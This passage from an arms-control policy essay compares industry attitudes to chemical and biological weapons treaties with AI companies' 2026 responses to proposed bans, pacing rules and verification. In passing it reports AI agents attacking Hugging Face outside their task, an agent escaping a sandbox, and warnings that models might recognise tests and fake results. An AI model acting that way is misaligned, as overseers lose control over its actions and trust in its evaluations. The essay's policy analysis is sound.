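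Chemical companies faced trade penalties if the United States stayed out of the CWC. Zedalis put American chemical exports in 1994 at more than $51 billion, though the penalties directly threatened only a small part of this trade. In the biological talks, India and other developing countries wanted to limit trade restrictions to countries outside the protocol. Western governments resisted because they also wanted to keep the Australia Group's controls on some members. American drug companies therefore faced no settled penalty if their government refused to join. This is good evidence that the two industries had different incentives by the late 1990s, but the CMA had adopted its policy in 1987, long before the ratification fight.

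The US government wanted to protect its own sites in both negotiations. In the chemical talks, concern about military sites led it to narrow the industry's June 1991 proposal for wider inspections. In the biological talks, Britain proposed in January 1998 that declarations under the BWC protocol include details of nearby buildings, such as waste treatment plants. American officials objected because their defence laboratories contained many sensitive facilities unrelated to the BWC. Secrecy gave the government a reason to favour weaker inspections, which PhRMA also wanted, so the drug companies had allies in the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce.

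Tucker also emphasised a difference in how officials treated the two industries. In 1978 the American delegation to the chemical talks invited the CMA to advise it, and the two built trust over several years. The White House, by contrast, did not consult PhRMA on its January 1998 compromise. This probably worsened relations, but it cannot fully explain PhRMA's opposition, because PhRMA had stated its conditions well before then. The CMA may also have been easier to consult because it already favoured a ban.

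A comparison of only two treaties cannot measure how much each of these many differences contributed. The value of the secrets and the harm to trade from staying out seem the most likely explanations for the companies' behaviour, because they also explain PhRMA's support for the CWC. Chemical inspections threatened fewer of its members' most valuable secrets, and rejecting the CWC could have disrupted trade in chemicals.

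### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Vaynman and Volpe offer a more general explanation, based on two features of a technology. One is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it to military use. Chemicals score low on distinguishability. For example, sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, odourless liquids.

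Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are more likely to learn secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Low distinguishability therefore makes inspections more necessary, while high integration makes them more dangerous to the country being inspected. The theory expects four kinds of outcome:

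| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrow agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | Almost no agreements, as with anti-satellite weapons |

Chemical technology and modern biotechnology receive the same two ratings. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Both also have many civilian uses, although armed forces used the weapons for only a narrow range of missions. Because the ratings are the same, they cannot alone explain why the chemical weapons treaty got inspections and the biological weapons treaty did not.

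Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by asking whether military or commercial secrets mattered more in each case. They argue that the chemical industry was already heavily regulated at home and had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor, so governments could persuade it to accept inspections. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries they wanted to protect. Vaynman and Volpe rate the support for their theory as strong in the chemical case but only moderate in the biological one, where the theory predicted that almost any agreement would be impossible.

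This account is plausible, but the two ratings leave out its most important parts. The judgment about which secrets mattered more also came from studying the same debates that the theory is meant to explain, so the two cases are not a very demanding test of the theory.

Some details also fit this explanation poorly. Drug factories were also heavily regulated at home. In 1991 the chemical industry asked for inspections at more plants than the US government would accept, so it did more than give in to government persuasion. The paper says the military saw few risks in chemical inspections, but American negotiators worked hard to keep some military sites out of routine inspections. It treats commercial secrets as the main obstacle in the biological case, although biodefence secrets were probably at least as important to the American decision.

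The theory might work better if it included the value of a technology's secrets as well as how widely the technology is used. Chemicals were at least as widely used in the economy as biotechnology, but an inspector could often learn less of commercial value from a mature chemical plant than from a biotechnology facility.

Technology also does not determine how much checking a government will demand. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The United States accepted the BWC in 1972 with no inspections, then rejected the protocol in 2001 partly because its inspections would not verify compliance, although peaceful biotechnology was hard to distinguish from weapons work on both occasions.

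Daley reads the theory more modestly. He thinks the protocol failed partly because of ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and that the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle. His reading fits the record better than treating the failure as inevitable, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves accept that other factors affect arms control.

### Whether early bans are easier

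A company has less reason to oppose a ban on something it has not yet built or sold. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses Vaynman and Volpe's two features to argue that controls on developing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may be feasible, partly because no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet.

The BWC seems at first to support early action. States signed it in 1972, a year before scientists introduced the recombinant DNA technique that led to commercial genetic engineering. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug, a treatment for diabetes, in 1982 and had approved more than 125 by 2000.

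But there is little evidence that the BWC succeeded because the biotechnology industry did not exist yet. The United States saw little military value in biological weapons and thought the Soviet Union had few incentives to cheat, according to Vaynman and Volpe. Companies were already using biology on a large scale, for instance to make antibiotics, but the ban exempted peaceful purposes and so did not threaten this work. PhRMA still supported the BWC's aims in 1996, when its members had far more invested in biotechnology.

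Timing mattered more for inspections. The BWC's negotiators left them out mainly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors, though they also recognised that effective inspections would be very intrusive because biology was so widely used in science and commerce. By the time diplomats tried to add inspections in the 1990s, the American drug industry was worth about $100 billion, by Tucker's figure, and had many more secrets to protect.

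Negotiators did not necessarily miss an easy opportunity in 1972, because biological inspections would have required a change in Soviet policy, however small the industry was. The Soviet Union did not accept mandatory challenge inspections for chemical weapons until 1987, five years after the first genetically engineered drug was approved. Leaving verification out also did harm. Paris recounts that in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological programme for twenty years, almost the whole life of the BWC up to then.

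The CWC shows that a ban with inspections is possible even when the industry is large. Chemical production had been part of most of the economy since the late nineteenth century, long before the treaty. The industry's size may even have helped, because its trade associations could advise negotiators and companies had foreign sales to protect.

The chemical industry had helped defeat the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, when it was much smaller, so waiting did not always make agreement harder. Companies may resist inspections most when their technology is new and valuable, and become more willing to accept them as it matures. This would fit biotechnology in the 1990s and the chemical industry by the 1980s, but it is a guess based on those same two cases, and the chemical industry's reputation and customers had also changed.

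The history of space arms control provides some evidence for acting early. In 1967, when satellites still had few uses, governments agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union then failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. By then, satellites had become important to armed forces and businesses. Vaynman and Volpe include space among their cases, but military dependence on satellites was a large part of the problem, so the example provides little evidence about the influence of companies alone.

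An early ban can also depend on inspecting things that companies already use. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out that the same data, algorithms and computing power can serve both civilian and military purposes in foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems behind many products. Even if a prohibited system did not exist yet, checking that no one was building it could require access to an established industry's secrets. Similarly, drug companies did not make biological weapons but still had to consider inspections of their vaccine plants.

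Two cases are too few to establish a rule about timing. They were also not independent, because the protocol's negotiators borrowed from the CWC and drug companies could watch how chemical inspections worked. The treaties also differed in their weapons, their politics and the value of the secrets at risk. Still, the cases show that a ban can precede a major industry and lack effective checks, and that governments can agree on inspections after an industry has become very large. Whether biotechnology companies would have accepted inspections if governments had proposed them in 1972 remains unknown.

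## How AI companies have responded to proposed bans and limits

In 2026 the leading AI companies repeatedly asked for rules on their own work, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, delayed or paused training. Neither has supported a general ban on more powerful AI. The clearest prohibition both have backed would stop another company, the chip maker Nvidia, from selling its more advanced chips to China.

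### The money at stake

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the value of the American chemical industry's shipments in 1991, unadjusted for inflation.

Eleven days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent that day. The delay evidently did not scare investors away, though the rise doesn't show that they welcomed it, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, which sell business software, fell the same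 day. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) linked their fall to Amodei's remark that Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software with its own.

An Axios article, reposted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), contrasted AI companies' requests for limits with the long history of businesses fighting limits. The Chemical Manufacturers Association was an earlier exception. It worked for a chemical weapons ban, partly to influence the rules and protect its image. But its members no longer made the weapons that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans, while AI companies are discussing limits on their main product.

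### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter about frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Pacing the Frontier (2026), the letter's website, later listed 1,171 signatories.

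The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of AI development later. They did not ask any company to slow down. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab.

The companies' own replies were more varied. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic said its research pointed to a need for such tools. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Like the American Chemical Society's resolutions in the 1970s, the signatures are better evidence of opinion in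 the profession than of company policy.

Staff opinion may have hardened since then. Axios reported in late November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

### Amodei's September essay and the White House accord

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act without constant supervision) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

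Amodei proposed three steps:

- embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, agreed between companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He also said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm the result, not halting training.

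OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, backed the general direction.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to police themselves. Amodei later wrote that the accord called for steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. But the accord is voluntary, and Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his essay. By then President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

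### Two proposals on one day

The companies made more detailed proposals on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarised its five principles:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release
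- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors
- power to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety

Suppose that on 1 January a company finishes training a model that is far better at programming than its predecessor. Under a 60-day rule, the company could use the model for safety research immediately, but could not use it to improve the next model until early March. Its researchers would have those 60 days to study how the model behaves, and a regulator could extend the period.

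Some safety researchers considered this too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, said in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that no one knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They feared that case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement. Their objection applies most directly to Amodei's second and fifth principles. It applies less to the waiting period, which does not depend on anyone judging a model correctly, although a government would still have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger the wait.

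Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei published his own piece. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

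OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number, but Pachocki admits that it is hard to compare between companies. It also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because the company calculates them with internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

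Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They relied on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wanted a law because one careless company could endanger everyone.

Google and Microsoft made less specific statements. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

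### A withdrawn pledge and two pauses

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed it to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before its models crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with public goals that it described as non-binding.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that a promise binding only Anthropic made little sense while its rivals were "blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, replied that by this logic Anthropic should push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts so far seemed to lag behind. Sofi (2026) recounts this exchange in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*.

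In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic moved the main training of its next model from November to January and may delay it further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

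These pauses are better evidence of caution than essays, because the companies gave up time. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, so it gave up less, and Amodei presented its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next generation, which is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to require. This fits Kaplan's argument that a company can accept stricter limits if its competitors must accept them too.

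Amodei also believes in a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that a company leading the field also speeds it up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this is a poor trade-off because Anthropic's idea of good practice is still inadequate for superintelligence.

The companies have also built up their own weapons expertise. Sofi notes that Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and that OpenAI reportedly sought a researcher on biological and chemical risks. These specialists do work similar to an inspector's, but they report to company management. The OPCW wants to cooperate with AI companies but cannot make them share their test results.

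### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). On 16 October the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The draft was narrower than the principles Amodei published six weeks later.

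| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | An unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold passed without matching safety |
| Sources of risk | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from the developer's control | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, national security |
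| Who can block it | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators, under a clear procedure |
| What they can block | Release or use | Training, internal use or release |
| State laws | Overrides some | States may set stricter rules |

The draft would let a judge act on a risk before anyone was hurt. But the word "imminent" could still be a serious obstacle, because a regulator might have good reason to think a model could help someone make a biological weapon without being able to show that anyone was about to try.

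Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would review companies regularly and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the findings. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no federal agency besides the Commerce Department could stop a model's development or use. In the BWC protocol talks, PhRMA made a comparable demand for a high standard of evidence and a vote before any investigation.

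Anthropic had a recent reason to want limits on the government. In June, the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under Anthropic's draft law, officials would have needed a judge's approval to take similar action. Anthropic has not given the suspension as its motive. A spokesperson described the draft as a way to let the government block dangerous uses of the most powerful models.

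Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. He was much harsher after the November essay, saying that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did none of the sensible things Amodei now described. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws in practice. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to the next strong federal bill will be better evidence of the company's position than either man's statements.

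### State laws

American states have passed more AI safety laws than Congress has, so companies care a great deal about whether a federal law would override them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a safety bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed Wiener's milder SB 53, which became law and requires frontier developers to publish how they manage risks.

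OpenAI argued in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI at around today's level should face minimal new burdens and no "50-state patchwork". In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Anthropic's position has moved back and forth. In June it said that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Its October draft would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed.

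### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, investors and executives funded both sides of a fight over regulation in the congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, supported candidates who favoured light national rules. Its backers included Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, supported candidates who wanted stricter oversight.

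Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Official filings show lower figures, but they run only to 20 October and leave out the last two weeks of the campaign. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reported about $34 million in independent spending on federal races by Leading the Future and about $39 million by groups that wanted stronger safeguards.

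The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. The Anthropic-backed side spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI safety law, and roughly $8 million was spent to defeat him. He lost 39 percent to 35. His defeat shows that AI money could not guarantee a seat, but it may still have worried other lawmakers considering sponsoring a similar law.

Leading the Future had the better overall record, electing 41 of its 48 candidates to Public First's 10 of 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, and most of those in competitive races lost, according to *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Wired). One who lost was a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the AI committees' biggest bet of the general election according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South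 Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

Public opinion had turned against the industry by then. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 percent did not. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI committees were changing their tactics in response. Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, according to the New York Times. Two months later he co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits. These events fit, but do not prove, the view that companies support limits when opposing them becomes damaging, as the chemical industry probably did.

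The committees did not campaign for or against a ban on superintelligence. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes states' power to make their own rules as a key point of contention. Public First was therefore helping legislators who wrote state laws, while Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of those laws.

### Who supports a ban, and on what

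In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligent AI in the United States, and would temporarily halt work on some less advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations. The bill remains in committee.

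Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The waiting period he proposes would still be a limited ban, since it would make one use of a new model illegal for two or three months.

OpenAI's leaders have become somewhat more open to limits. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might require global surveillance. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This commits OpenAI to a condition for building superintelligence rather than to a ban, and the company would apparently judge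 for itself whether it had met that condition.

Some people in the industry had signed broader appeals as individuals. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its signatories included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. A month later, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

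Anthropic and OpenAI both support three bills on advanced technology, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The others would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad and restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. In late November, lawmakers were negotiating to add all three to a defence bill that Congress has to pass before the end of the year.

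Amodei defends export controls on security grounds, but they would also hold back Chinese competitors. The CMA's 1991 proposal for wider inspections would also have burdened foreign rivals, but it covered the CMA's own members. Under the export bills, by contrast, Nvidia and the makers of chipmaking equipment would lose sales.

Chip makers have different interests from the AI companies they supply. Slower AI development could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips at home, and export bans would cut its sales abroad. The day before employees published their July letter, Nvidia announced a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to develop safety and cybersecurity tools, an approach that would not require anyone to buy fewer chips.

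Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could also lose customers under the restrictions Amodei wants on China's remote access to data centres. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services and develop AI, so such a rule could hurt their cloud business but help their AI business.

Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify. They cannot recall a model after release, so an order to suspend it would have little effect on copies already in use. A rule that relies on suspending models therefore suits companies such as Anthropic, which run their models on computers they control.

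David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and start-ups cannot. He argued that rules designed for a company with a single family of models would not work for many small, customised models. The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft partly addresses these objections. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This spares start-ups but leaves out small downloadable models that worry safety advocates.

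An American waiting period would not apply to Chinese developers, but the chip ban would restrict their access to chips. If American companies slowed down while Chinese ones kept full access, the Chinese companies could catch up, which is why Amodei wants export controls alongside pacing. Chinese companies have the opposite incentive, because they would benefit from limits on their American rivals and lose from the chip ban, the only prohibition those rivals have agreed to support.

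## Which AI prohibitions a commercial AI sector could accept

AI companies are harder to persuade when a prohibition would restrict their own work instead of a supplier's or a rival's. The history of the chemical and drug industries suggests three questions to ask about any such proposal:

- Is the forbidden capability also the product?
- Can outsiders check compliance without exposing the company's weights and training methods?
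- Do companies lose something if there is no agreement?

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. They are as easy to copy as the engineered microbes that drug companies would not let inspectors sample. Two treaties are too few to prove that these questions decide what an industry will accept, but the questions help predict where it will resist.

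| Proposed ban | Is it the product? | Can outsiders check without exposing company secrets? | Cost to companies of having no agreement | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | No | Yes, but military secrets are at risk | Very small | Acceptance |
| Models built to help make biological weapons | No, but legitimate biology overlaps with it | Partly, by testing finished models | Blame and blunt new rules after an attack | Acceptance of a ban on the purpose, resistance to a ban on the capability |
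| Generating child sexual abuse material | Not for the leading companies | Mostly | Small, because national laws already apply | Acceptance |
| Training toward AI that improves itself without human direction | Nearly | Not yet | An expensive race, though the leader might prefer it | Resistance, unless rivals are bound too |

### AI control of nuclear launch

No AI company is known to sell a system that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and only nine governments could use one. Under a ban, companies could still sell armed forces almost everything else, such as software for analysing intelligence.

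Inspectors checking a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons would have little reason to look at a company's training methods. They would need to examine military command systems, which are among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and the government could change the software after they left. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. The United States also accepted the BWC in 1972 without a way to verify compliance, when it saw little military value in the weapons it was giving up.

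Companies could support this ban and would lose almost nothing by it, so their support would be weak evidence that they would accept a ban on anything they sell.

### Models that help make biological weapons

Companies would also lose very little from a rule against building a model for the purpose of making biological weapons. They would lose far more if the rule covered every model that could help, because a model that can explain how to grow a virus for a vaccine can provide part of what a weapons maker needs to know.

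The BWC avoids this problem by banning agents according to their purpose. But a general-purpose model has millions of users, and the company that makes it cannot know all their purposes. A regulator would probably have to test what the model can do and how well its safeguards stop dangerous requests. Companies would then argue over the tests, since a failed test could delay a product.

Testers can question a model without receiving its weights, so these checks need not expose a company's main secrets. The checks are less reliable if the company wants to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the results. A company could also submit one model for testing and release another.

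Specialised biology models pose a further difficulty because training one may take few chips. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and they acknowledge that smaller systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. Large companies could comply fully with a ban while a small laboratory built a dangerous model.

Those companies still have reasons to want a rule. As with DNA screening, it would stop careless rivals from undercutting careful companies. If a terrorist used any company's model in an attack, governments would probably impose hasty restrictions on every company.

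### Child sexual abuse material

The leading AI companies do not sell this material, and producing or possessing it is already a crime in many countries. A ban on generating it would therefore not eliminate any legitimate market. As with biology, a ban on every model capable of generating it would be much broader and could cover ordinary image generators.

Outsiders could check much of a company's compliance by testing its filters and searching its training data for known illegal images. Neither check requires the company to reveal how it trains its models. However, a tester who gets a model to produce an illegal image may have committed a crime, so governments would have to authorise particular testers.

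Open-weight models are harder to control because a user can remove the safeguards and run the model on a private computer. A treaty inspector at a data centre would not find this use, but the police might, through the kinds of investigation they already use against people who share such images.

A government can also ban this material without waiting for other countries or an international inspection system, because the ban does not make it fall behind in an arms race. This makes the ban easier to adopt than one on military or research capabilities, though enforcement will remain incomplete.

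### Training AI that improves itself

A ban on training meant to produce AI that improves itself without human direction would restrict both a future product and how companies already develop their models.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should treat a model as dangerous if it can automate AI research, because such a model could produce a dangerous successor. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. But Amodei, who opposes a halt, also cited faster AI-driven research as a reason to slow down.

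Checking compliance with this ban would be very intrusive. A model can help with research after training ends, so inspectors would have to watch how the company uses it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors might also have to interview researchers regularly about their work, the details of which are some of the most valuable information a company has.

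The words "without human direction" would also cause trouble, because a company could employ someone to approve hundreds of experiments a day without reading them, then claim that a human was in charge. Inspectors could more easily enforce a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed, because they could compare the date a company finished a model with records of when it first used the model for research.

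Competition gives companies a reason to want an agreement, since each fears that if it slows down, a rival will move faster. But Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting lead has little incentive to accept monitoring, while one that expects to fall behind may welcome it. The same is probably true of companies.

The large chemical companies did not sell chemical weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for asking AI companies to give up their main source of growth. This objection is much weaker for bans on AI control of nuclear launch and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which would not affect any legitimate market.

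Even a ban on self-improvement need not end AI sales. Barnett's plan would let companies keep running existing models for customers, as long as those models were not dangerous. But companies are building data centres assuming that models will keep getting better, so revenue from existing models might not repay the investment. Companies seem more likely to accept a temporary limit that also binds their rivals than a permanent ban.

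### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Barnett's plan would prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. The European Union already applies extra safety duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Such limits are attractive because large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, which are hard to hide.

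The difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a company can perform with 10,000 chips in three months. A government prohibits training runs of that size or larger and leaves the threshold unchanged. Two years later, the same capability could require far less:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall after two years | Operations needed | Chips needed for three months |
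|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 1,100 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 280 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 3 |

In every row, a company could now develop the forbidden capability without breaking the rule. Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the threshold could lose a little or almost all of its usefulness within two years.

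Chemical thresholds don't become outdated in this way. A tonne of thiodiglycol makes about as much mustard gas today as it did in the 1980s. Chemists can invent more toxic agents, but they cannot make a tonne of mustard gas from a few kilograms of its ingredients. The CWC's tonnage limits can therefore stay the same for decades.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability is falling are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate by finding newer models that match an older one's capability with less compute, but sometimes has only a few models to compare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that the benefit of both depends on the scale of training. Small developers may therefore gain less each year than the usual estimates suggest.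 *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need compute to discover better methods, so a limit on compute could slow the decline in compute requirements.

A government could lower the threshold every year, but a lower threshold would cover more universities and small companies doing harmless work. According to research Ansari cites, a threshold low enough to stop dangerous small models would disrupt many legitimate projects.

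Companies could also evade a threshold by dividing their work. Ansari describes an analysis by RAND, an American research institute, of the model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. In theory, its developers could have presented this as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Regulators would need to combine records from different cloud providers to notice the split.

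### Declarations and managed access at a data centre

An AI company would declare its chips, their locations and its large training runs instead of chemicals and tonnages. In Daley's example, the United States and China require companies to declare these runs in advance and keep records that are hard to alter. A joint technical body compares the records with lists of chips and asks for managed access if something looks wrong.

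Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into four checks:

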